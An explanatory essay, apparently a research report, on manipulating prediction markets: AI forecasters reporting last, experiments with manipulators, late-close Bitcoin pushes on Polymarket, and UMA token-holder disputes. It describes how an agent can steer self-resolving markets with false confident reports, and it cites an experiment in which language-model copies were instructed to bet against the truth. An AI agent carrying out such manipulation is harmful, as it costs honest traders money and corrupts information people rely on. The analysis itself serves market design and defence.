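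### The case for putting an AI last

There is a good argument for deliberately giving an AI the last position. The market needs a well-informed final forecaster, and an AI that had read every report and all the relevant research might know more than anyone else available. Its single report could provide as much evidence as dozens or hundreds of people, each of whom the organiser would otherwise have to pay a flat fee. Reserving the last position for a chosen AI also prevents anyone else from taking it by filing more reports.

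In *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models*, Della Penna (2024) proposes a mechanism in which people write what they know in ordinary language, and a language model chooses the outcome and decides what to pay each of them.

The paper's main example shows what this could add. Two hidden facts, X and Y, are each 0 or 1, and the question is whether they differ. Three people each have a clue about X that is right two-thirds of the time, and three others have similar clues about Y. A clue about only one fact leaves the chance that they differ at 50%, so nobody has a reason to move a market that starts at 50%. A model that reads all six reports can take the majority view on each fact and compare them. It would be right about 62% of the time, and more reports would raise that figure.

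Della Penna proves that honesty is an equilibrium under three conditions:

- The model must understand the world well enough to choose a nearly optimal outcome from honest reports.
- People's information must overlap so much that a false report either looks inconsistent with the others or makes the model's forecasts worse.
- The people reporting must care only about their payments.

When nobody can observe the outcome, the model pays people according to how consistent it finds their reports. Everything then depends on its judgement.

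*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) works out a drawback of this overlap in the same kind of example. One person's report decides the majority 44% of the time when three people report on each fact, but only about 5% of the time when 21 do. With that many people, if pay depends only on the model's shared answer and the true outcome, a lie hardly affects the liar's pay, and a small outside interest can outweigh that effect.

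An AI that reports last will also make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on whether people can predict them. Random errors that average out leave Ana's best report at 0.8. But if the AI's report is always 0.1 too high, she should report 0.9, and everyone else who knows about the error should adjust in the same way. The market would then match the AI's report, and an organiser could mistake this for independent confirmation.

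Forecasters can easily discover consistent errors when the AI is a widely available model. They can ask it the question before they trade, or test it on similar questions. They may find that it ignores some kinds of evidence or gives too much weight to confident writing. The market would then reward them for understanding the model, which is useful to the organiser only where the model is right.

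Paying advisers more does not necessarily help. In an example from Della Penna's 2026 paper, the true answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", but the evaluator favours "yes" whatever an adviser reports. Suppose it answers "yes" 60% of the time instead of the correct 50%. The difference, 0.1, is the leakage, which measures how far the label used for payment departs from a reference label the adviser can't influence. An adviser who earns $1 for matching the evaluator expects 60 cents for saying "yes" and 40 cents for saying "no". If the prize is $100, the advantage of saying "yes" grows from 20 cents to $20. Higher pay can outweigh a fixed outside interest, but it raises the reward for exploiting the evaluator's bias by the same proportion as the reward for good information.

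Adding more copies of the AI doesn't solve the problem either. If an organiser fills all 21 buffer places with copies of one model that have read the same documents, the copies together contribute roughly one piece of evidence. With clues that are right 80% of the time, the guaranteed limit on Ana's gap would then be 0.75 instead of the intended 0.01.

The copies could also make the market far too confident. Suppose five copies each report as if they had found a separate 80% clue, when they all rely on the same one. Each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so someone who believed the clues were independent would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1 and report 0.999, although the evidence supports only 0.8. Different models may also share errors, and researchers have measured how often they do.

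Reserving the last place for an AI also removes the protection of the random close, because the AI, or whoever controls it, knows that its report will be final. If it has an outside interest, it no longer has to weigh that interest against the 84% chance of being scored. The organiser therefore has to rely entirely on having chosen a trustworthy AI.

### Steering the answer from an earlier position

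An agent that reports early can also steer the answer if others think it knows much more than they do. Suppose an agent has a private clue that is right 99% of the time and points to "no", but the agent has an outside interest in "yes". The market stands at 0.5, and the agent reports 0.99. Then 21 people report honestly, each with a clue that is right 60% of the time. They have no reason to suspect the agent, so they treat its report as very strong evidence. On average, the final report will be about 0.88, although the agent believes the probability is 0.01.

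The agent pays surprisingly little for this.

| Expected pay at $100 a unit | Reports 0.01 honestly | Falsely reports 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-settled market | $64 | −$387 |
| Self-resolving market, 21 later forecasters | $64 | $11 |

Lying costs the agent about $450 in the truth-settled market but only $53 in the self-resolving one, because its false report also raises the reference answer. An outside interest worth $100 would make this lie profitable, whereas the agent in the earlier example needed one worth $8,500 to gamble on being last.

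A longer buffer would eventually correct the lie, but the organiser may not know how long it must be. When the weakest clues are right 60% of the time, a single agent whose clue is right 99% of the time raises the number of later forecasters needed for a gap of 0.01 from 223 to 383. Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably consider it very unlikely that human forecasters will hold arbitrarily powerful clues. An AI agent with access to private records, or with much better analysis than the other participants, could come closer to holding such a clue.

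Other traders might protect themselves by discounting reports from an agent with something to gain. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) studied a prediction market in which one participant may have such an interest. If everyone knows the interest exists, the market can still combine all the traders' information in many cases, because the participant can earn the others' trust by making a costly move. If the others are unsure whether the interest exists, and it would be large if it did, they can no longer trust the participant's moves.

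It is harder to earn trust this way in a self-resolving market. A costly move is convincing only if it would be too expensive for a liar, and in this market a lie costs less the more people believe it. The agent's owner can also keep a side bet private, so other traders may never know whether there is an interest they should allow for.

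## What do experiments on market manipulation show?

Most experiments on manipulation use markets that later pay out on the truth. When someone pushes the price away from what the evidence supports, other traders can profit by pushing it back, and the experiments test whether they do. The results are useful for a market that settles on its own final report only if other traders would still correct the price without a payout on the truth.

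### Paying traders to distort the price

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) had people trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that depended on the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push it up. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) explain in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the manipulation failed because the other traders knew these traders wanted a higher price and allowed for it.

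Oprea and Porter (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watched the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. The manipulators earned a bonus if observers guessed a particular value. They tried to move the price, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

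The manipulators in both experiments bore their own trading losses, and each would have preferred another manipulator to pay for pushing the price. Deck and colleagues removed these obstacles. They used the same kind of asset and clues, with eight traders and 20 three-minute periods. In 16 of the periods, the market was joined by a single manipulator who knew the true answer and held a third of the money. Manipulators were paid nothing for trading, only for how much a group of forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong outcome.

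Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that all eight clues together justified, or 0.59 when the traders had extra cash. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. The forecasters' investments no longer tracked the evidence either, and novices tended to back the wrong outcome. The manipulators mostly kept the price near the middle, where forecasters could learn very little from it, rather than pushing it consistently toward the wrong answer.

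The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of their periods, even though they had no reason to care about profit, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9%. Knowing the answer must have helped the manipulators, but Deck and colleagues also describe an experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) in which a program with no information bought early and sold late regardless of profit. The program made money while the human traders lost money, though it had no significant effect on the final price.

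Offers that nobody had yet accepted still contained some information. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The forecasters who earned the most ignored the price and watched whether buyers or sellers had more offers outstanding. Deck and colleagues wonder whether a more sophisticated manipulator would exploit this by also placing misleading offers, which would be easy for a capable AI agent.

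Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so all their results with manipulators come from a single group of eight traders, and another group might have coped better. Their experiment does show that manipulators' failures in earlier experiments depended on their having modest funds and a reason to care about losses.

In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) asked participants acting as managers to choose policies with the help of market prices. The managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present. Even when nobody was manipulating the market, suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies.

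### Can a manipulator make prices more accurate?

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make a market more accurate because other people profit from correcting them. Suppose a market stands at 0.7, and an hour's research would show that the right figure is 0.8. Under the log score at $100 a unit, the researcher would expect to earn about $2.60 by correcting the price, which is probably too little to justify the hour. If a manipulator has pushed the price to 0.2, she would expect to earn about $83 from the same research.

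In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. The average target doesn't affect prices, because the other traders allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the reward for being informed, which leads more traders to do research.

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, object that the model assumes everyone knows the average target and how widely targets vary, which lets traders easily cancel out the expected bias. They also point out that the result concerns average accuracy and doesn't apply to market scoring rules. A decision-maker who consults one market once may see a badly distorted price even if such prices are accurate on average.

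The experiment by Deck and colleagues shows that Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on informed traders having enough money to oppose the manipulator, and perhaps enough time to find out that something needs correcting. It doesn't refute the argument, because its traders received fixed clues and could not respond to a manipulator by doing more research.

### Attacks on election markets

Real markets give traders more time and more ways to find information. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied apparent and deliberate attacks on three election markets. On 15 October 2004, a single trader's sales on the TradeSports exchange cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. The effect was no longer statistically detectable about five minutes after the attack began. In a September attack, the price fell 13 points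 and took about 45 minutes to recover.

If the October trader had immediately bought the contracts back, he would have lost more than 10% of his investment. The attack may still have served its purpose, because it got widespread press coverage for about $20,000, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also collected 3,701 daily prices from election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party officials openly bet on their own candidates. They found 46 occasions when newspapers reported charges of manipulation, staged bets or bluffing. When the charge was that someone had pushed up a Democratic presidential candidate's odds, the price rose by about 12 points over two days and then fell sharply. With state and city elections included, prices were still somewhat high five days after alleged attempts to push up Democrats' odds. These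 are newspaper allegations, and real news may have caused some of the price movements.

For a cleaner test, one of them made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the trades contained no information about the election. The trades totaled $3,116, or about 2% of all trading in these markets. On average, they raised the price of the contracts he backed by about 4% in the first half hour. Half of this increase disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

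The Iowa Electronic Markets included two linked markets, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's vote share. When the experimenter traded in only one, the price in the other barely moved, which suggests that other traders did not mistake his trades for news. When he traded in both, as someone with inside information might, the effect on prices lasted about a day. An agent that can make a false signal consistent across several markets may therefore be more convincing.

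### Random shocks in 817 markets

Eleven trades are too few to show much about small, lasting effects. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on Manifold, where users trade on thousands of questions with play money. At the time, users could convert winnings into charitable donations. The markets were well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 40% had happened about 40% of the time.

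Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in the second until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average "yes" and "no" prices. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days, which is still more than half its original size. The 60-day figure is less certain than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points, but an effect of zero is very unlikely.

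Before running the experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi expected prices to recover much more than they did. In their model, a price may not recover fully for two reasons. The first is that correcting it costs money and involves risk. In a simulation with 11 traders who held different beliefs and had limited funds, a price pushed from 0.50 to 0.55 moved only about 40% of the way back, even though none of the traders changed their minds about the question.

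The other reason is that traders learn from the price. The model represents this as

new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief,

where λ (lambda) is the weight a trader gives to the market. If a trader believes 0.50 and λ is 0.4, a push to 0.55 raises her belief to 0.52. She then has less reason to undo it. If λ is 1, everyone accepts the new price and it never recovers.

If this is right, markets should be harder to move when people can find a probability elsewhere, or when more people are trading. Rasooly and Rozzi compared the gaps after one week. The second column covers markets that had the feature, or at least the median amount of it.

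| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature, or more of it | Gap without it, or with less | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |

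All five differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Since Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign these features at random, something else about the busier markets may have made them harder to move. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders, only 37% of the push disappeared within a week.

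These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would cost more than 200 units of play money (worth about $2 in donations) to move by 5 points. Other traders therefore had little to gain by correcting the distortions. But many markets that people consult on obscure questions are also small, and a program could afford to make the same trade in thousands of them.

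The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi spent an average of $15.72 per market to move 110 Manifold markets up or down by 4 points, using a currency that users could exchange for dollars. The gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank substantially but remained on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the initial change disappeared, compared with 51% in the play-money markets.

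Earlier studies probably found quicker recoveries for several reasons. Camerer (1998) placed bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi note that racetrack bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be, which makes a false price easier to recognise. They also suspect that a 5-point change looks plausible but a very large one does not. The 2004 crash in Bush's price was too large to pass for ordinary trading.

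The researchers believe their results understate the danger, because they made only one trade in each market and always moved the price by the same amount. A real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the size of its trades. It could also leave persuasive comments, which the experiment didn't test.

### What if the other traders are suspicious?

Whether a false price lasts depends partly on what people think of whoever set it. In Chen and colleagues' theory of outside incentives, a participant can earn trust by making a costly move, but the theory assumes that the participant also cares about trading profits. Huang and Shoham consider a manipulator who cares only about getting the highest possible final price. The manipulator trades first under a market scoring rule, and an honest trader follows.

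If the honest trader knows about the manipulator, he ignores its trade and reports what his own evidence implies. If he suspects nothing, the manipulator pretends to have the most favourable clue possible, and the trader believes it. If he is unsure, the manipulator may do better by sometimes pretending to have a slightly weaker clue, because the most favourable one may be so rare that anyone who claims to have it looks suspicious.

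Suspicion of manipulation protects the market only because the honest trader trades after the manipulator. Huang and Shoham note that if the manipulator trades last, it can set the price as high as it likes, even if everybody knows what it is doing.

They also simulated a market that limits how far one trade can move the price. A manipulator pretending to have extreme evidence usually needs more turns to reach its preferred price than an honest trader does. The organiser can therefore stop the market once only one trader still wants to push the price further. When the limit was small enough, that trader was the manipulator more than 80% of the time in most cases. In the best cases, stopping early removed about 90% of the error. The method worked less well when honest traders also often had very favourable evidence, because the manipulator then looked much like everyone else.

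### Markets of language models

AI traders may correct one another poorly if they make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Ten copies started with $100 each and traded on 50 two-option questions from a test of common misconceptions. Each copy chose an answer and stated its confidence, and a fixed formula turned these into a bet.

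The errors of any two honest copies had an average correlation of 0.70. If N forecasters have errors with correlation ρ (rho), a standard formula puts their value at

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4, and a thousand would be worth hardly any more. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy answering alone.

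Part of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers evaluators prefer. In another model of the same size, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing models from different developers helped, but their errors were still correlated at about 0.40.

Begin and colleagues then told some copies to work out the true answer and bet against it. For comparison, they had the copies debate the question instead of trading.

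| Adversaries among the ten copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the market did surprisingly well against nine adversaries. Two features of the set-up probably helped. The adversaries often shared the honest copies' misconceptions, and betting against a misconception means backing the right answer. The copies also carried their winnings and losses over from one question to the next, so those that were usually wrong had less money to distort later prices.

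In another version, the adversaries skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was already above 0.65. With eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. Begin and colleagues interpret this as self-deterrence, because overturning a confident market is expensive. But the adversaries skipped those bets because the experimenters' program made them, not because they judged the bets too expensive. If the program checked the price of the actual correct answer, as the description of the rule implies, it filtered out many of the adversaries' harmful bets but kept those they made when the market was wrong. Some of the remaining bets would have corrected a shared misconception, which may explain why this market was more accurate than one with only honest copies.

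The experiment is better evidence about shared errors than about manipulation by capable agents. Its adversaries did not plan ahead, coordinate or choose how much to bet, and they used a model far weaker than those available in 2026.

### Would traders still correct the price without a payout on the truth?

Suppose a manipulator pushes the price from 0.50, the right figure, to 0.55. In a truth-settled market, a trader who knows the right figure can expect to earn about 50 cents, at $100 a unit, by moving the price back. In a self-resolving market, the same correction pays only if the final report is below about 0.525, so at least half of the push must disappear by the close. Otherwise, she loses money and the manipulator gains the same amount.

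The Manifold results give a rough idea of what might happen if a manipulator moves the price from 0.50 to 0.55 when the right figure is 0.50, and the price change fades at the average rate that Rasooly and Rozzi measured.

| Market closes after | Share of the push remaining | Manipulator's expected pay, truth-settled | Manipulator's pay, self-resolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 75% | −$0.50 | +$0.25 |
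| 30 days | 69% | −$0.50 | +$0.19 |
| 60 days | 56% | −$0.50 | +$0.06 |

The amounts are small because the push is small, but the manipulator now makes money instead of losing it. In markets with recent trading, where about half of the push remained after a week, the manipulator would roughly break even. The calculation may overestimate how much traders would correct the price, since Manifold's traders expected the truth to settle their bets. Traders in a self-resolving market might still correct it about as much if they answer the question as asked, as people seem to have done in the urn experiment.

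The most reassuring laboratory result could reverse in a self-resolving market, where forecasts are scored against the last report. Traders in the 2006 experiment knew that some people wanted a high price, so they could profit by selling to them. In a self-resolving market, they would do better to shade their forecasts upward. Hanson and Oprea's argument also fails if the manipulator reports last, because a manipulator who is paid a flat fee has no trading losses that would reward others for doing research.

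The evidence that people learn from false prices applies more directly, since it doesn't depend on how the market pays. The finding by Deck and colleagues that a well-funded manipulator can leave observers with no useful information also applies more directly. An independent forecast, like those on Metaculus, might still help people recognise a distorted price, but it wouldn't guarantee them a profit from correcting it.

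The field experiments also gave other traders hours or weeks to respond, whereas a last mover gives them no time. If TradeSports had closed at the bottom of the October 2004 crash and settled on its own price, someone who had sold Bush contracts at 54 would have gained 44 points on each. The real market settled on the election result, so that seller lost 46 points on each when Bush won.

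## How have people moved the official answer that bets are paid on?

The trader who attacked the Bush contracts in 2004 could move their price, but not the election result that settled them. With some other bets, traders can influence the official answer itself. Some pay according to an asset's price at a set moment, and a trader can move that price by buying or selling the asset. Others pay according to a vote whose voters may include people who hold bets.

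### Pushing a price just before it counts

In the earlier example of a bet on a company's closing share price, a trader lost $5,000 raising the shares from $49.90 to $50.01 and collected $100,000 on the bets. The same purchase an hour before the close would have been almost useless, because other traders would have had time to bring the price back. The trader also profited because the bets were all-or-nothing, so crossing the $50 threshold was worth $100,000. The 11-cent rise would hardly have changed the value of bets that paid in proportion to the share price.

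The classic model of this tactic, by Kumar and Seppi (1990), concerns futures, which are agreements to trade something later at a price fixed today. If the seller must deliver the asset, a manipulator can buy up the supply and charge the seller whatever she likes. Cash settlement prevents this, because the loser just pays the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the last day. But in their model, a trader with no special knowledge of the asset can still expect to profit by taking a futures position and then trading the asset to move that last-day price. Her profit falls toward zero as more manipulators compete.

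### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Polymarket, a betting exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract on 12 February 2026. The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the round at or above its starting price, and a new round begins every five minutes, day and night. The official prices come from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

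*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, covers the contract's first eight weeks. It compares Bitcoin trading during those weeks on Binance, the largest crypto exchange by volume, with trading over 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket launched the contract or its fifteen-minute and four-hour versions. In the median round, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. A manipulator has to outweigh only the last few seconds of that Bitcoin trading, and in half of all rounds Bitcoin ended less than 0.07% from where it began.

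After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of a typical round, measured relative to the earlier part of the round, was about 50% higher than in 2025. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in undecided rounds, where Polymarket's price was between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. These made up about 6% of rounds and are the ones a small push to the price is most likely to decide.

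Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the price movement then reversed in undecided rounds and a tenth in the others. A reversal suggests that the trades carried no news about Bitcoin's value. However, most of the movement remained, so some of the late trading may have reflected real information.

Dai and colleagues next selected the 10% of rounds with the largest late push, relative to typical trading earlier in the same round. They did not use the bet's result or price to select these rounds. The table shows how often the less likely side won with and without a large push on Binance in its favour.

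| Favourite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins, ordinary rounds | Underdog wins, large push in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90 cents to $1 | 1.0% | 34.2% |

A contract that costs 10 cents, pays $1 if it wins, and wins 34.2% of the time returns an average of $3.42 per dollar spent, before subtracting the cost of moving the official answer.

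Dai and colleagues found 821 wallets, out of 243,155, that had traded in at least five of the pushed rounds and made at least $2,000 from them. These wallets made $8.2 million in the pushed rounds and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the pushed rounds, or about $4,700 a round, compared with about $220 a round in the others. Market makers, the professionals who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost only $0.6 million. They had withdrawn many of their offers near the end of undecided rounds.

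These profits are weaker evidence than the results in the table. Dai and colleagues chose the wallets because they were profitable, and some traders in any large group profit by luck. The researchers also could not match the wallets to the people who placed the Binance orders.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the pushes were innocent hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk, which could lift the price at the close. But when one side already costs more than 90 cents, a small move in Bitcoin barely changes the contract's value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet when a push favoured the underdog in those rounds, the underdog won a third of the time. Second, market makers' exposure built up steadily through each round, while the matching Bitcoin purchases came in the final seconds.

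The statistical case for manipulation is therefore strong, although it can't establish who manipulated any particular round.

### Longer contracts and average prices

Dai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a longer contract, which gives Bitcoin more time to move well away from its starting price. In their model, some orders come from informed traders and the rest are random, and a late push can change the result only if the earlier buy and sell orders nearly balance. If informed traders place one order in five, the chance of an exact balance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 4% after fifty.

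Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract fits this prediction. It uses the same official prices, but it increased late trading on Binance by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal afterwards.

The second remedy is to settle bets using an average price rather than the closing price. If the average covers 60 seconds, a push in the last ten seconds moves it only a sixth as far as it moves the price itself. A trader who could once win by lifting Bitcoin $10 at the close would now have to hold it $60 higher for ten seconds.

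Polymarket announced on 30 July 2026, a month after Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper, that it would adopt this remedy. By 14 August it was using a 60-second average for the five-minute contract. From then until the end of October, undecided rounds no longer attracted extra late trading. When the favourite cost more than 90 cents, the underdog won 2.5% of rounds with a large push in its favour and 2.0% of ordinary rounds.

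Using an average would make late pushes less successful even if traders behaved as before. The disappearance of the extra trading is better evidence of manipulation, because traders reacting to news would have had no reason to stop when Polymarket changed its formula. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that manipulators had begun spreading their pushes over the whole minute.

The profit test picked out 921 wallets in the 79 days before the rule change. These wallets made $7.4 million in pushed rounds during that period, but only $8,000 in the 79 days after the change. The new rule doesn't explain the whole fall, because some of the earlier profit came from luck that would have faded anyway.

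### When token holders vote on the answer

Most events have no market price to settle a bet, so somebody must declare what happened. When traders disagree about a Polymarket contract, the decision goes to UMA, an arbitration system whose voters hold a cryptocurrency token of the same name. UMA's *FAQs* and *DVM 2.0*, a guide to its voting system, set out the rules.

1. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a bond, a deposit that they lose if the answer is rejected.
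2. Anyone else can challenge the proposal by putting down a bond of their own, usually within a period of two hours to two days. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the official answer.
3. After a challenge, people who have deposited UMA tokens vote. They have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 hours to reveal them, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's deposit.
4. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all deposited tokens choose it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise, the question goes to another round.
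5. Anyone who chose a losing answer or failed to vote loses 0.1% of their deposit, which the winning voters share.

UMA lets software bots do any of these jobs, though people still control how the bots behave.

The voters' rewards are report-settled, since a vote counts as "correct" if it agrees with the winning side. UMA expects honest voters to converge on the truth because it is the answer they can most easily expect one another to choose. The voters' incentives resemble those in Keynes's beauty contest, except that the result also decides what traders on Polymarket earn.

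Suppose holders of 80% of the tokens vote "yes" and the rest vote "no" or don't vote. A voter with 10,000 tokens gains 2.5 tokens by voting "yes" and loses 10 by voting "no". If she believes the truth is "no" but expects "yes" to win, she expects to be 12.5 tokens better off voting "yes". That sum is small enough that she may prefer to be honest, but a modest bet on Polymarket could easily be worth more.

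A large holder can change what the other voters expect. If one person holds 40% of the deposited tokens, no answer can reach the required 65% without her. She still needs holders of another 25% to agree with her, but those who know her opinion have a reason to match it, because that is the only way they can earn the reward.

UMA's *The power of blind consensus* argues that sealed votes prevent this kind of coordination, because voters can't see each other's votes until it is too late to change their own. However, voters discuss disputes in an online chatroom before they vote, so a large holder can announce her view without revealing her ballot. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* points out that traders can also keep buying and selling the contract during the vote. A large holder could therefore vote for an answer and then bet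 on it.

UMA's main protection is the value of its token. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their deposits, and UMA expects a corrupt verdict to make the token's price collapse before they can sell. UMA also says an attacker would need 65% of all tokens, although its voting rule requires only 65% of the deposited ones.

The threat of a collapse in the tokens' value would probably deter voters from giving an obviously false verdict on a famous event. It deters them less when a contract's wording is unclear, because they can defend either answer. A voter who owns 1% of the tokens also bears only 1% of the total loss in their value, but keeps all the winnings from her own bet.

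A few people hold much of this power. Nicole and Pogkas, in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, report on nine wallets with enough tokens to sway disputes. *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*, from Outlook Money, says they cast roughly half of all votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. According to Briefs, 230 disputed contracts went to a UMA vote in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

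### Strategy's Bitcoin sale

One dispute in 2026 was over a contract on whether Strategy, a company known for buying Bitcoin and promising not to sell it, would sell any by 31 May. The company sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May, but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. By then, somebody had proposed "no" as the official answer. Estimates of the trading in this contract range from more than $60 million, in Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), to $80 million, in a Coinspeaker report.

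Traders who had bet on "yes" argued that they had won because the sale happened before the deadline. Polymarket argued that the sale didn't count because nobody had confirmed it by then. Some UMA holders gave the same reason, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, and the vote confirmed "no".

The official answer was wrong if the question was whether Strategy sold Bitcoin by 31 May, but right if the question was whether anyone could confirm a sale by then. Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York state court on 3 July, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices, as The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports. The Defiant's *Traders sue Polymarket CEO Coplan over Strategy market decision* reports that their complaint accuses Polymarket of changing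 the question by publishing a "clarification" after the fact. The traders also say the contract named Strategy's regulatory filings as the source that would settle it.

If the complaint is right about the clarification, Polymarket may have been the last mover as much as any token holder was. UMA's voters earn more when they agree with one another, and a public statement from Polymarket gives them an obvious answer to agree on. The court does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026. It could decide the contract claim without finding that any voter was dishonest.

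### The Iran peace contract

A larger dispute followed within weeks. Polymarket had offered contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal by various dates. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that total trading reached $479 million, including $177 million on the 15 June deadline. By that date, both governments had announced a memorandum of understanding, but traders disagreed about whether it counted as a permanent peace deal.

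Supporters of "yes" pointed out that both governments had publicly confirmed the deal. Its text also promised an "immediate and permanent end to military operations". Supporters of "no" replied that the deal gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final agreement and left Iran's nuclear programme unsettled. They also argued that nobody formally signed it until 17 June. That day, Donald Trump told reporters that he might resume bombing if he didn't like the deal.

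By 17 June, more than 99% of the voting power had backed "yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), and "yes" became the official answer. One trader who lost about $2,300 calculated that the seven largest voters, who all voted "yes", held 50.3% of the voting power, and that the largest alone held 16.7%. He concluded that these seven had in effect decided the outcome.

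His figures don't quite support that conclusion. Seven holders with 50.3% could have blocked "no", but they needed other voters to reach 65%, and nearly everyone else who voted agreed with them. The near-unanimity doesn't show that "yes" was right either, because voters who had doubts but expected "yes" to win would have voted the same way as voters who found the rules clear.

### Ambiguous wording or manipulation?

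Both disputes were about wording that reasonable people could read in more than one way. Showing that a voter manipulated the result would require evidence that she voted for an answer she believed was false, probably because she had bet on it.

There is good evidence that voters have the opportunity to profit from the outcomes they decide. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, described in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. The true share could be higher because voters can bet through wallets that nobody has linked to them.

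DL News found in an earlier investigation that prominent members of one traders' chat group had won thousands of dollars on disputed contracts and rarely lost money on them. It could not verify claims that bettors had gamed the disputes, and one of the winners denied wrongdoing.

A stake in the outcome doesn't prove that a vote was dishonest. A trader who sincerely reads the rules as favouring "yes" will probably buy "yes" contracts and then vote "yes". A more revealing test would compare how the same people vote on similar wording when they have bet on "yes", bet on "no" or made no bet.

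## What changes when an AI decides the official answer?

The token holders who ruled on the Iran contract may have had bets on it. An AI model has no betting account unless somebody gives it one, so several companies have proposed letting AI models settle bets instead. The crypto industry calls any service that supplies a contract's official answer an "oracle", and usually calls AI resolvers "AI oracles".

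### How an AI resolver works

A resolver starts work after the deadline and has to find out whether something happened, which is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting. A typical system follows these steps.

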